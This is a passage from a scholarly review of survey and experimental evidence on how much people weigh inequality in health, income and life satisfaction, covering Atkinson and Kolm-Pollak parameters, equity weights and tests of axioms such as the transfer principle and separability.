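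Robson and colleagues separated the two motives in the Netherlands by asking the same people twice. The groups were first labelled "Group H" and "Group L", for high and low health, and then described as the richest and poorest fifths, with all the numbers unchanged. The median ε was 5.36 both times. Among people whose answers allowed a comparison, 52 percent gave the poorest fifth the same weight as Group L, 31 percent gave it more and 18 percent gave it less. Everyone answered the version without income labels first, so some people may have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent. The researchers chose this order because anyone who had already seen the income labels would probably have carried them over to the anonymous groups.

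In the benefit trade-off task, the poor always have worse health, so a respondent who wants to help the poor and one who wants to help the sick would choose the same programme. An earlier British experiment, reported in *Aversion to Health Inequality* (Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti, 2023), separated these two motives. Its 337 participants divided a budget among three imaginary individuals. Each individual's healthy years equalled the resources they received times a multiplier, which varied between individuals and between rounds. In the first ten rounds, the individuals were identified only by initials. In the next ten, they also had randomly assigned incomes, so the poorest could be the one who gained most from each unit of resources.

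How people respond to the multipliers reveals their ε. A participant with an ε of 1 gives everyone equal resources, whatever the multipliers. One with a lower ε gives more to those who benefit most, and one with a higher ε gives more to those who benefit least. As ε rises towards infinity, everyone ends up with the same number of healthy years. In the anonymous rounds, the median ε was 3.2. Maximising total health would usually have meant giving everything to one individual and leaving the other two with no healthy years, so it is not very surprising that no participant did so.

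Incomes made little difference for most people. About 72 percent showed no statistically significant preference for rich or poor, 23 percent gave the poorest individual more health than the richest, and 5 percent did the reverse. In a final set of rounds, the researchers told participants how much of the difference in multipliers was due to income. On average, participants gave the poorest individual almost the same share of health whether none or all of the difference was due to income, although ill health caused by poverty might be expected to seem more unfair than ill health that merely accompanies it.

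With the median ε of 3.2, a health gain to someone with 62 healthy years gets 1.75 times the weight of the same gain to someone with 74. Adding each participant's own priority for the poor raises the median weight to 2.4, slightly below the Dutch figure of 2.6. These two studies support a weight of around 2 to 3 better than one of 7, and suggest that most of the weight comes from concern about health itself.

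Participants in the allocation experiment disagreed widely, which a single value of ε does not show. About a sixth had an ε below 0.9, while almost a third had one of 15 or more and aimed for nearly equal health. When Robson and colleagues treated all the anonymous choices as if one representative person had made them, they estimated ε at 1.4, compared with a median of 3.2. In a simulated choice between two policies, the one with more total health ranked higher at 1.4 and the more equal one ranked higher at the median, though only 51 percent of participants would have agreed with the median ranking.

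### Health and income side by side

The economist James Tobin suggested in 1970 that people might accept inequality in income but object to it in necessities such as health. Income differences can reward effort, whereas people need good health for almost everything else they might want to do. Surveys that compare attitudes to the two kinds of inequality have produced conflicting results.

Cropper and colleagues found more aversion to inequality in health than in income. When asked the leaky-bucket question about income, 41 percent of their American respondents refused even a lossless transfer. The average tolerated leak implied an ε of 0.21, which corresponds to giving up about 5 percent of average income for full equality. When choosing between cleanup programmes, the average respondent would accept a 22 percent higher average cancer risk if everyone faced the same risk. That average excludes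 the 29 percent who always chose equal risks, even when both regions would have been safer under the unequal programme.

This comparison is weak evidence for Tobin's idea because the method changed along with the subject. Cropper and colleagues used a leaky transfer for income and a choice between distributions for health. These methods give different values even when both are about income, so the difference might have appeared even if people's attitudes to income and health were identical.

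Hurley and colleagues used the same method to measure aversion to inequality in income and in health. They described an imaginary country with five equal groups and asked residents of Ontario to choose between its actual distribution, copied from Canada, and a more unequal one with a higher average. Each of the 1,964 participants first saw a scenario about income, health or the two together, and the researchers used only that first answer in their estimates. They varied the unequal distribution so that someone with an ε of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3 would be indifferent between the two. The mean ε was 3.27 for income and 1.17 for health, whereas Tobin's idea suggests that it would be higher for health.

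The average ε for health describes almost none of the participants. About half chose the more equal distribution in the version for an ε of 1, and 48 percent did in the version for an ε of 3. When the researchers fitted two groups to the data, each contained about half the sample, one with an ε of 0.3 and the other with an ε of 7.3. People who chose the more equal distribution mostly mentioned fairness or the worst-off group. Those who chose the higher average mentioned the average or the chance for some people to live longer.

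The design may have encouraged this split. The unequal option raised average income by 10 percent but average healthy life expectancy by only 1 percent, about eight months, because Hurley and colleagues considered a 10 percent gain, about seven years, unrealistic. With such a small health gain, participants may have responded to the words "more equal" or "higher average" without weighing one against the other. The Finnish leaky transfer raises the same doubt, because support barely changed when the leak grew.

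Costa-Font and Cowell (2024), in *Specific Egalitarianism?*, also used one method for both income and health. They asked about 2,000 people in England in each of 2016 and 2017 which society would be better for an imaginary grandchild. Their parameter, which differs from Atkinson's ε, is the percentage of average income or health that a person would give up to reduce relative inequality by 1 percent. In 2016 it averaged 1.50 for income and 0.92 for health. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) In 2017 the researchers added a follow-up question to narrow down each answer, and the averages fell to 0.84 for income and 0.81 for health, which are not significantly different. Here too the answers clustered at the extremes, with many people strongly averse to inequality and many apparently in favour of it.

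The high values of ε in the benefit trade-off surveys mostly reflect the small ratio between life expectancies. They are not evidence that people care more about equality in health than in income, because neither study that held the method constant found greater aversion to inequality in health. It is also unclear what people mean by health. McNamara and colleagues found signs that the British public objects less to inequality in the quality of life than to inequality in its length. Health economists usually combine the two in the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY), which counts a year in poor health as a fraction of a year in full health.

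### Use in cost-effectiveness analysis

Researchers want to estimate ε for health mainly so they can use it in *distributional cost-effectiveness analysis*, which compares programmes by their equally distributed equivalent instead of their average benefit. Robson and colleagues apply the English values to two ways of spending the same budget to increase bowel cancer screening. One sends a reminder to everybody, and the other targets people in the most deprived areas. Per 100,000 people, the universal reminder gains 4,000 QALYs on average and the targeted one 3,850. With an ε of 10.95, the equivalents are 3,260 and 3,310, so the targeted reminder ranks higher.

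The targeted reminder ranks above the universal one only if ε is greater than 8. In the English survey, an ε of 8 means being indifferent between the programmes when programme B brings the poorest fifth to about 65.9 years. The median respondent's point of indifference was between 65 and 66, and almost all of that range favours the targeted reminder. The next answer on the list, "equally good" at 66, gives an ε of 7.43 and favours the universal one. The Dutch median of 5.36 also favours the universal reminder, so an English health official who replaced the English survey of 244 people with the more carefully screened Dutch one would choose the universal reminder instead of the targeted one.

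Yang and colleagues note that economists have already used the English values in evaluations. An official value would go further by committing an agency to the same trade-off in every decision. In 2019, McNamara and colleagues urged a body such as Public Health England or NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, to set a reference level so that analysts could present comparable results. They suggested that a citizens' council might help choose the level.

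NICE had already tried such a council, with 26 members, in 2006. Sixty percent wanted to focus resources on the most disadvantaged, even though 83 percent agreed that resources should go where they would have the greatest impact on the whole population. McNamara and colleagues recommend that analysts test a range of values for inequality aversion. They also point out that setting no value is itself a choice, because the calculation then gives no weight to reducing inequality. A high value also harms some people, who would have lived longer under the programme with the larger total gain.

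## Judgments about life satisfaction

A respondent may accept a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one that loses some of the money only because money does more for the poorer person. Questions about well-being itself are meant to remove that reason, so that any loss respondents still accept reflects priority for the worse-off. Schokkaert and Tarroux consider the scarcity of such questions the main limitation of survey research on prioritarianism.

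Two recent British studies use *life satisfaction*, a person's rating, from 0 to 10, of how satisfied they are with their life nowadays. Almost 90 percent of OECD governments now ask for this rating, according to Layard and Oparina, who prefer it to income partly because income can't capture what it is like to fall ill or lose a job. Analysts who evaluate policies by life satisfaction normally add up the points, so a rise from 2 to 3 counts as much as a rise from 9 to 10. Most respondents in both studies reject that rule, but the studies' estimates of how much more the lower rise should count differ widely.

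### Rating each step

Layard and Oparina surveyed 2,068 British adults through the polling company YouGov in August 2025. Respondents first rated their own lives, then read about the British population's scores and the limits on public budgets. Layard and Oparina asked them to suppose that helping someone move from 2 to 3 in life satisfaction is worth 100 units. Respondents then rated each of the seven higher steps by moving a dial between 0 ("not at all important") and 100 ("very important"). The steps started at 2 because only about 1 percent of people in Britain report a lower score, which makes such lives hard to imagine.

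The median importance fell to 49 for the step from 9 to 10, so one point for someone at 2 counts about as much as two points for someone at 9. This corresponds to a tolerated leak of 51 percent.

Layard and Oparina estimated ε by fitting a line to the logarithm of each rating against the logarithm of the starting level. In the Atkinson function the slope of that line is −ε, and they found an ε of 0.48. The medians at the two ends of the freely rated steps give the same value, since ln(83/49) divided by ln(9/3) is 0.48. With this ε, social welfare is roughly the sum of the square roots of people's life satisfaction.

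The table compares the medians with that function and with a Kolm-Pollak function whose κ, 0.102 per point, reproduces the first and last values.

| Step | Median rating | Atkinson, ε = 0.48 | Kolm-Pollak, κ = 0.102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) | 100 | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 82 | 90 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 72 | 82 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 64 | 74 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 59 | 67 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
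| 8 to 9 | 50 | 51 | 54 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

The Kolm-Pollak function fits better in the middle of the scale, where the Atkinson function is as much as 10 units too low. The Atkinson parameter ε also depends on treating 0 on the scale as a true zero, whereas the Kolm-Pollak parameter κ does not. Layard and Oparina fitted only the Atkinson function.

In their policy example, one policy moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and another, at the same cost, moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. The second policy gains more unweighted points, but with the median weights of 100 and 50, the first scores 100,000 and the second 75,000. The second policy would have to help 2,000 people to match the first.

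That calculation takes a rating of 50 to mean that a step is worth exactly half as much as one rated 100, but respondents may have meant only that it was less important. They never had to make a trade-off, and nobody asked them whether helping 2,000 people at 8 is as good as helping 1,000 people at 2. The dial also stopped at 100, so nobody could rate a higher step above the first one, and the wording presented the first step as very important. Both features encourage answers that favour the worse-off.

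Confusion probably pulled the estimate the other way. Layard and Oparina asked afterwards whether the questions had made sense and how easy they were to answer:

| Answer, from 1 (no sense, very difficult) to 5 (complete sense, very easy) | Share for "made sense" | ε by sense | ε by ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
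| 5 | 27% | 0.61 | 0.51 |

People who struggled with the questions tended to give every step the same rating, which produces an ε near zero whatever they believe. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion. Among people who found the questions clear, ε was 0.61 to 0.68, which implies an equity weight of about 2.5 to 2.8 between levels 2 and 9, rather than the 2 implied by 0.48. But some respondents may have said the questions made no sense because they think a one-point gain is worth the same whoever gets it. More educated respondents found the questions clearer, which fits confusion better than principled disagreement but doesn't rule out disagreement.

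One reason to expect a lower national figure is that the sample seems to underrepresent very satisfied people, who are the least averse to inequality. Respondents who rated their own lives at 7 or below had an ε of about 0.5, while those at 8, 9 and 10 had 0.32, 0.24 and 0.14. Only 10 percent of the sample rated their lives at 9 or 10, whereas the survey's introduction put the national share at around a quarter.

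Other choices in the analysis also change the estimate of ε by more than its standard error of 0.013. Including the fixed first step lowers ε to 0.39. Keeping the 353 ratings of zero, which Layard and Oparina dropped because zero has no logarithm, gives 0.42. Fitting the mean instead of the median gives 0.62. Some differences between groups also depend on such choices. With the median, ε falls from 0.55 among people under 35 to 0.36 among those aged 55 and over, but with the mean it hardly changes with age. People with higher household incomes were somewhat more averse to inequality than people with lower ones, the reverse of what Capozza and Srinivasan found for income inequality in America.

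### Gambling between lives

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between outcomes instead of rating them. They recruited 300 British adults online, with quotas for age, sex and political party, and described five imaginary lives, labelled A to E. Person A loves a well-paid job, spends a lot of time with family and friends, and plays sport almost every day. Person C has a dull job that covers the essentials and wishes for closer relationships. Person E can't work for physical reasons, always feels lonely and often struggles to pay the bills. Participants gave lives A to E median ratings of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

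In the policy questions, participants acted as policymakers and chose between two options. For example, the first option would give everyone life D, and the second would give some people the better life C and the rest the worse life E. Participants learned that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. At first, the second option would leave one person in two with E. Anyone who refused it saw the same choice with one in five, then one in ten, one in a hundred, and so on down to one in a million.

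Suppose a participant refuses at one in five and accepts at one in ten. Cooper and colleagues place the point of indifference between the two on a logarithmic scale, at p = √(0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.14. If U stands for the value of a life, then

U(D) = p × U(E) + (1 − p) × U(C)

and rearranging gives the ratio

[U(D) − U(E)] / [U(C) − U(D)] = (1 − p) / p

which here is 6.1. The fall from D to E counts 6.1 times as much as the rise from D to C. Cooper and colleagues call this ratio *loss aversion*. A ratio of 1 is neutral.

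The next question compares C with a gamble between B and D, and the one after that compares B with a gamble between A and C. Each answer gives the size of one step relative to the next, so the ratios can be multiplied along the chain. If the ratio is 4 each time, moving someone from E to D counts 4 times as much as moving someone from D to C, 16 times as much as from C to B, and 64 times as much as from B to A. Another question in the chain has death as the bad outcome. Participants also answered a personal version of the whole chain, framed as a medical decision in which they alone faced the gamble.

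The median ratio was 4.0 for society and 2.2 for personal risk, excluding the questions about death. Cooper and colleagues classed 87 percent of participants as averse to inequality and 79 percent as averse to personal risk, and 73 percent were more cautious for society than for themselves. When the bad outcome was death, the median ratio for society rose to 30.6, and some participants refused even a one-in-a-million chance of it.

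The list of odds makes the 87 percent less certain than it looks. Accepting the first gamble gives a ratio of 0.4, while refusing it and accepting the second gives 2.2. A neutral or nearly neutral participant has to get one of these two ratios, and anyone who hesitates at even odds may count as averse.

Aversion to inequality had no detectable link to politics. Its correlation with a five-question left–right scale was −0.05, and comparing voters of different parties showed no difference either. With about 270 participants, the study could have missed a weak link but not a strong one. This is surprising, because Republicans in Capozza and Srinivasan's experiment gave less priority to the poor than other participants did. Cooper and colleagues suggest that questions about life satisfaction don't trigger people's loyalties on economic policy. The gambles also don't describe the current distribution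 of life satisfaction, so participants had no status quo to defend or attack.

Cooper and colleagues normalised people's answers so that each person had equal influence, then used them to calculate an equally distributed equivalent for the actual distribution of life satisfaction in Britain, where the average is 7.45. That distribution would be as good as everyone having 6.53 by the mean of participants' policy answers, or 5.69 by the median. The public would therefore give up between 0.9 and 1.8 points of average life satisfaction for equality. Layard and Oparina's ε of 0.48, applied to a distribution like the one they described to respondents, implies giving up only about a tenth of a point.

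People may have refused gambles because they overestimate small chances of a bad outcome. Cooper and colleagues tested this with a formula from earlier research on how people weigh probabilities. According to the formula, the typical person in that research would treat a one-in-a-million chance as one in 500, 2,000 times too high. Correcting for this reduced the sacrifice from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74 points across the personal and policy answers. Correcting instead for the most extreme person in that research, who would overweight the same chance by a factor of 30,000, reduced it to at most 0.36 points. Most participants remained averse, so overweighting could explain more than half of the size of the effect but probably not its direction. The correction is a guess for chances below 1 percent, because nobody has measured how people weigh them.

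The correction matters for moderate odds too. The median participant's ratio in each policy question about living states was 6.1, which comes from refusing at one in five and accepting at one in ten. For the typical person's weights, the formula cuts that ratio to about 2.4. (The overall figure of 4.0 is lower than 6.1 because Cooper and colleagues averaged each participant's answers on a scale that limits the influence of extreme ones.)

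### The two results on one scale

Layard and Oparina compare the studies by setting the value of raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 at 100. The first column of figures below adds up their median ratings in pairs, and the second applies Cooper and colleagues' ratio of 4.0 at each step.

| Move | Layard and Oparina | Cooper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 to 6 | 83 | 25 |
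| 6 to 8 | 70 | 6 |
| 8 to 10 | 54 | 2 |

Cooper gave Layard and Oparina two other ways of combining participants' answers. One values the move from 8 to 10 at 7.4, and the other, which corrects for small probabilities, values it at 12.8. The move is therefore worth more than 50 in the study that used ratings and between about 2 and 12 in the study that used gambles. An Atkinson function that reproduces these figures has an ε of about 0.5 for the ratings and between 1.8 and 3.5 for the gambles.

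Much of the gap arises because the ratios are multiplied across links. In the ratings, each two-point move counts 1.2 to 1.3 times as much as the move above it, compared with 4 times in the gambles. Over three links, that becomes a factor of less than 2 in the ratings and 64 in the gambles. Multiplication also makes the gamble results very sensitive to the list of odds. If a participant's ratio is 2.2 at every link, the move from 8 to 10 is worth about 9 units. With one different answer per question, the ratio becomes 6.1, the next value on the list, and the move is worth less than half a unit.

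Layard and Oparina compare the gap to the one in income research between leaky transfers and choices between societies. But their own question isn't a leaky transfer, because nobody loses anything in it, whereas somebody always loses in Cooper and colleagues' unequal policy. If people weigh losses more heavily than gains, as Fleurbaey and Zambrano's conjecture about questions on sacrifice assumes, the gambles should give the higher figure even for a judge with settled views.

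Unlike the ratings, the gambles force a trade-off, and the described lives give participants a common idea of what a 4 or an 8 means. But a cautious answer may have little to do with inequality. Schokkaert and Tarroux review an experiment in which 92 students in China divided money both behind a veil of ignorance and in a purely personal gamble. For 51 of them, the researchers found no difference between the two. Cooper and colleagues' participants were mostly more cautious for society than for themselves, but that may not reflect inequality aversion either. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to be careful with other people's lives, or may be unsure what others would want. They did not include a version in which the policymaker is unaffected, which would have removed the personal risk.

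The personal gambles also raise doubt about whether asking about life satisfaction removes the problem with money. A ratio of 2.2 means that, for the median participant, losing two points matters about twice as much as gaining two, even when nobody else is involved. One explanation is that a point at the bottom of the scale is worth more to the person who has it than a point at the top, just as a dollar is worth more to Sam. In that case, only a factor of about 1.8 in the societal ratio of 4.0 reflects priority for the worse-off. Layard and Oparina defend equal spacing with evidence that people's answers vary between occasions by about the same amount at every level of the scale. Cooper and colleagues reply that people can perceive the points as equally spaced without valuing them equally. They also cite a 2018 study that asked people to trade years of life for satisfaction, without any probabilities,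 and found only a mild difference in value between low and high points, which suggests that some of the 2.2 is a reaction to gambling.

### Treating well-being like money

A judge who has an ε of 0.48 over well-being, and who believes that well-being rises with the square root of income, should have an ε of 0.74 over income. Yet questions about leaky transfers of income usually give values below 0.5, and Layard and Oparina describe their result as not very different from those. If people considered that extra money benefits the poor more, and then also gave priority to the worse-off, ε should be clearly higher for income than for well-being. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in country and method, but it raises the possibility that people respond in much the same way to any scale that runs from low to high.

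Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, found direct evidence of this. Their subjects judged how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were, and cared less about changes at the high end. They also rated how good each outcome was for the individual, and these ratings already rose more slowly at the high end. When Greene and Baron described the distributions by those ratings instead of by dollars or years, the subjects discounted the high end again, to an equivalent degree. In one experiment with gambles, subjects were likewise averse to risk in utility as well as in money.

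Greene and Baron argue that people have a sensible rule of thumb, that each additional amount of a good thing matters less, and extend it to utility, which already includes this discount. On this view, neither ratings nor gambles about life satisfaction reveal a considered priority for the worse-off. A prioritarian could accept the findings about distributions and reply that prioritarianism recommends discounting a second time. The gambles are harder to explain that way, because people can be averse to risk in their own utility without being concerned for those who are worse off.

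Asking the same people the same kind of question about income and about life satisfaction should reveal the mistake, if it is one. People who distinguish income from life satisfaction will have a lower ε for life satisfaction. Their answers will be similar if they apply the same rule of thumb to everything. Neither British study asked respondents about income.

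## Whether people's judgments fit these functions at all

Every estimate of ε or κ so far assumes that respondents judge distributions by an Atkinson or a Kolm-Pollak function. The fitting procedure usually produces a number even for people who don't. To test this assumption, researchers break the functions down into *axioms*, the general principles they imply, and ask people about one axiom at a time.

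Both functions imply the transfer principle for any ε or κ above zero. They also imply *monotonicity*, the principle that raising one person's income without changing anyone else's is an improvement. *Integrating equity and productivity in health evaluation* (2026) defines a third axiom, *separability*, as the principle that when a change affects only some people, the comparison should depend only on those people.

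### Five incomes in Alfaland

Schokkaert and Tarroux review work by the economists Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell, who tested these ideas on 620 students in Bonn, Koblenz, Stockholm, London and Tel Aviv. The students read about Alfaland, an imaginary country whose inhabitants differ only in income. For each pair of income lists, they said which would make the community better off, or that both were equally good. They then read the axioms in words and could change their earlier answers, though few did.

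Only 47 percent of the students agreed with the transfer principle when they saw numbers, and 33 percent when they read it in words. For monotonicity, the figures were 54 and 55 percent. The students who did not agree include those who considered the two lists equally good, so these figures do not mean that half of the students thought a transfer to a poorer person does harm.

One question compared incomes of (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) with incomes of (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). The only difference is that the person with 7 has given one unit to the person with 4. A judge with an ε of 1 compares the products of the incomes. The transfer raises the product for these two people from 28 to 30, so it is an improvement. It is also an improvement under any other positive ε or κ.

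Many students disagreed, although almost all approved of a transfer from the richest person to the poorest. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest that those who disagreed were looking at the poorest person, who has 1. The disputed transfer widens the gap between that person and the next-poorest from 3 units to 4. Someone who thinks it is bad for the poorest person to be left further behind can reasonably prefer the original list.

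That reasoning conflicts with separability. If the two people with 4 and 7 were the whole society, the same student would presumably approve of the transfer. The student's verdict changes because of a third person whose income does not change. An Atkinson or Kolm-Pollak function rules this out because it adds up individual scores.

Most surveys that estimate ε describe only two people or two groups. If separability fails, an equity weight from a two-person question may not apply when there are others below, between or above the two. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a similar problem in learning how people want automated decision rules to work. Researchers usually ask about one case at a time, but a priority such as egalitarianism can concern what the rule does across all cases. Flanigan and Si show that some of these priorities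 can't be detected from answers about single cases. Similarly, a two-person survey can't detect that a respondent cares about a third person's relative position.

The evidence against monotonicity is weaker. Students mostly rejected it when the person who gained was already near the top. Schokkaert and Tarroux also review an experiment with real payoffs in the United States, Russia, Taiwan and China, in which people behind a veil of ignorance violated monotonicity in only about 10 percent of comparisons. They caution that people in a laboratory may think the aim is to earn as much as possible.

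Judgments in the laboratory fit the transfer principle less well. Students in Hannover ranked twelve income distributions for other people. Among the seven with the same average income, an equal income of 30,000 for everyone came fifth by average score, and the distribution with incomes of 20,000, 25,000, 30,000, 35,000 and 40,000 came first. A judge with any positive ε or κ would have ranked complete equality first among the seven.

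### Ratios, gaps or neither

Each of the two families also has an axiom that the other lacks. Amiel and Cowell (1992), in *Measurement of Income Inequality*, asked 1,108 students to compare incomes of (5, 8, 10) with (10, 16, 20), which doubles them, and with (10, 13, 15), which adds 5 to each. On the relative view behind the Atkinson function, doubling leaves inequality unchanged and adding 5 reduces it. On the absolute view behind the Kolm-Pollak function, doubling increases inequality and adding 5 leaves it unchanged.

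Thirty-seven percent gave the relative answers and 17 percent the absolute ones. Jancewicz, in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, repeated the questionnaire with 131 Polish students, of whom 16 percent gave the relative answers and 26 percent the absolute ones. In each sample another 15 percent said that doubling increases inequality and adding reduces it, which fits Kolm's intermediate measures. The answers of about a third of the original students and two fifths of the Polish ones fit none of these views.

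Some answers fail to fit the functions because of the questionnaire. Twenty-four percent of the Polish students answered "the same" to both questions. Taken literally, their answers imply that (1000, 1002, 1003) and (1000, 2000, 3000) are equally unequal. Jancewicz interviewed some of the students who had given puzzling answers and found that "the same" sometimes meant "I don't know". When those who had answered "the same" twice ranked all three lists together, most put them at different levels of inequality. People may therefore hold more consistent views than their separate answers suggest.

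### A representative sample

Students are an unusual group, so the general public might agree more with the axioms. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) tested this in a web experiment with 1,028 French adults, chosen to match the population by gender, age, employment status and income. Respondents compared the incomes of five otherwise identical people before and after a lossless transfer of €1,000, and said which list was less unequal or that the two were equivalent. The table covers the 448 respondents who passed all the comprehension checks.

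| Transfer | Reduces inequality | Increases inequality | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the richest to the poorest | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| From someone else to the poorest | 59% | 12% | 29% |
| From the richest to someone else | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Among the three in the middle | 39% | 18% | 42% |

Across all the transfers, 52 percent of these respondents' answers agreed with the transfer principle, about the same as in the student studies. In the full sample the figure was 38 percent, so a more representative sample did not increase agreement with the principle.

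Aymeric and Magdalou report that up to 60 percent of respondents reject standard transfers, but that figure includes people who answered "equivalent". Respondents were told to choose this answer if they could not decide, so choosing it need not mean they objected. Only 18 percent of answers were that a transfer in the middle increases inequality, so the results show more doubt about such transfers than opposition to them.

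The question was also about inequality, and people can approve of a distribution they consider more unequal. Harrison and Seidl (1994), in *Perceptional inequality and preferential judgements*, found this in 1,773 questionnaires from German students when the more unequal distribution gave everyone a higher income. In the French experiment, however, the total never changed, so no distribution could give everyone more, and the two judgments could not have differed for that reason.

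### Weights that depend on rank

Aymeric and Magdalou fitted both the Atkinson function and a *rank-dependent* function to each respondent's 40 answers. A rank-dependent function weights incomes by rank, as the Gini-based function does. With five people, the Gini weights are 0.36 for the poorest, then 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04.

In the Alfaland example, the Gini-based function adds 0.28 for the person who gains a unit and subtracts 0.20 for the person who loses one, so the transfer raises the score. But the transfer can lower the score under a different rank-dependent function. If a judge's weights are 0.40, 0.15, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, it adds 0.15 and subtracts 0.20, a net loss of 0.05. The same judge approves of a transfer from the richest to the poorest, which adds 0.30.

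These weights violate separability. If the person with 1 had 20 instead, the person with 4 would be the poorest and the person with 7 the second-poorest. The transfer between them would then add 0.40 and subtract 0.15, so the judge would approve of it. An Atkinson function cannot reproduce this change in judgment with any ε.

Rank-dependent functions fitted about 70 percent of respondents better than Atkinson functions did. The median ε was 0.31 with one fitting algorithm and 0.74 with another. (Aymeric and Magdalou use ε for 1 minus the parameter reported here.) Every question compared a distribution with the result of a lossless transfer, so every positive ε implies the same answers to all 40 questions. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about when people make mistakes or overlook small improvements, and the gap between the two medians is not surprising.

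Aymeric and Magdalou also estimated a separate weight for each place, without assuming that weights fall from poorest to richest. The transfer principle requires the weights never to rise along the way. Only 10 percent of respondents met this condition with one algorithm and 36 percent with the other. Yet the median respondent's weights, calculated here from the medians that Aymeric and Magdalou report, look much like the Gini weights:

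| Place | Gini-based function | Median, first algorithm | Median, second algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Richest | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

A median can satisfy a rule that hardly anyone follows, because people break the rule in different places. Suppose three respondents judge three transfers, and each rejects a different one. Nobody accepts all three, but two of the three respondents accept each transfer, so the majority verdicts satisfy the transfer principle. Similarly, Aymeric and Magdalou constructed the "median respondent" in the table by taking the middle value at each point of the weighting curve, and different people supplied those values.

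Amiel and Cowell found the same pattern in a later study of 587 students in seven countries, whose results Aymeric and Magdalou reproduce. Majorities accepted four of the six transfers, but only 17 percent of students accepted all six. Mistakes account for part of this, since a student who believed in the transfer principle but made a mistake on one question in ten would accept all six only 53 percent of the time. But if each student's answers had been unrelated to one another, only about 4 percent would have accepted all six, so a minority does seem to hold the principle consistently.

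### When income is earned

The people in all these questions differed only in income. Outside such examples, people usually want to know why one person has more than another.

Schokkaert and Tarroux describe an experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden in which two online workers completed small tasks, and one was initially assigned $6 and the other nothing. Participants from Norway and the United States could redistribute the money at no cost. When chance had decided who received the $6, about 80 percent of Norwegians and 55 percent of Americans gave each worker $3. When the more productive worker had received it, the most popular choice in Norway was $4 for that worker and $2 for the other. Americans most often chose either that split or leaving the full $6 with the more productive worker.

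A judge with any positive ε or κ would choose $3 each in both cases. The available amounts were identical, so no other function of the final amounts can explain the change either, and participants must have used other information.

The distinction also applies to choices about risk. In another experiment, workers chose between a safe payment and a gamble. Participants were willing to move money to an unlucky gambler from a lucky one, but not from someone who had chosen the safe payment. Schokkaert and Tarroux find near consensus that effort should be rewarded and unavoidable bad luck compensated, although people disagree about what counts as effort.

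Some newer functions account for responsibility by dividing people into *types*, groups who share the same circumstances. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) derives one that values the income distribution within each type, then combines these values across types. Suppose two people have incomes of $10,000 and two have $30,000, and they are divided into two types of two people each. In a simple version, the value of a type is its average income, and the judge applies an ε of 1 across types. If each type has one person on each income, both averages are $20,000, so there is no inequality between types and the equally distributed equivalent is also $20,000. If one type has both low incomes, the averages are $10,000 and $30,000, and the equivalent is about $17,300. An ordinary Atkinson function with the same ε would give about $17,300 in both cases.

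This function still includes ε, but the parameter now measures aversion to inequality between types. Someone also has to decide which circumstances define a type, and a leaky-bucket question does not cover that decision.

### Income and what people make of it

Defenders of the standard functions have a good reply to the Alfaland results. Students judged lists of incomes, but they may have been thinking about well-being. If people suffer from falling behind others, a transfer in the middle of the distribution can harm the poorest person without changing that person's income.

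For example, suppose each person's well-being equals their income minus a fifth of the gap to the next-richest person. In the original Alfaland list, the well-being of the three poorest is 0.4, 3.4 and 6.4. After the transfer it is 0.2, 4.8 and 5.2, and the other two people are unaffected. Total well-being stays the same, but the product of the three falls from about 8.7 to 5.0, so an Atkinson judge with an ε of 1 over well-being rejects the transfer. This judge accepts separability and the transfer principle for well-being but violates both for income.

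The same belief could explain why some students objected to raising a high income. But not everyone thinks that such suffering should count. When the economist Matthew Weinzierl described a loss of well-being that came from envy, about half of his American respondents did not accept it as a reason for compensation. Respondents to earlier questions posed explicitly in terms of utility also gave limited support to the principle that a gain for one person is an improvement if nobody else loses. The reply therefore probably explains some of the rejections but not all.

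If the function applies to well-being, researchers cannot estimate ε from incomes alone. They also need to know how each person's well-being depends on other people's incomes, which none of the income surveys measured.

### What the parameters still summarise

An ε or κ is a convenient way to record a single answer, even if the respondent rejects separability. The axioms matter when an analyst applies the parameter to other people and other incomes.

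A positive ε matches most people's support for moving money from the richest to the poorest, at least when nobody has earned the difference in income. It is a poor guide to their views on policies that help people just above the poorest or take from people who worked harder. Even for transfers from the richest to the poorest, the size of ε is less certain than its sign, because a rank-dependent function can fit the same answers and imply different weights as incomes change.

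An analyst who uses ε or κ for a whole population therefore has to defend separability on grounds other than public agreement. One practical argument is that separability lets the analyst compare two programmes without information about the people neither programme affects, whereas a rank-dependent function requires knowing where those people rank. Schokkaert and Tarroux hold that unpopularity is no argument against an ethical framework, but they also ask whether there is some truth in the common view that the transfer principle becomes problematic in a society of more than two people.

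## Whether one person's benefit can be compared with another's

An equity weight makes sense only if a unit of benefit is the same thing for Ruth as for Sam. A dollar is the same unit for both, but economists and philosophers have long disputed whether anyone can compare two people's well-being.

### From Robbins to Sen

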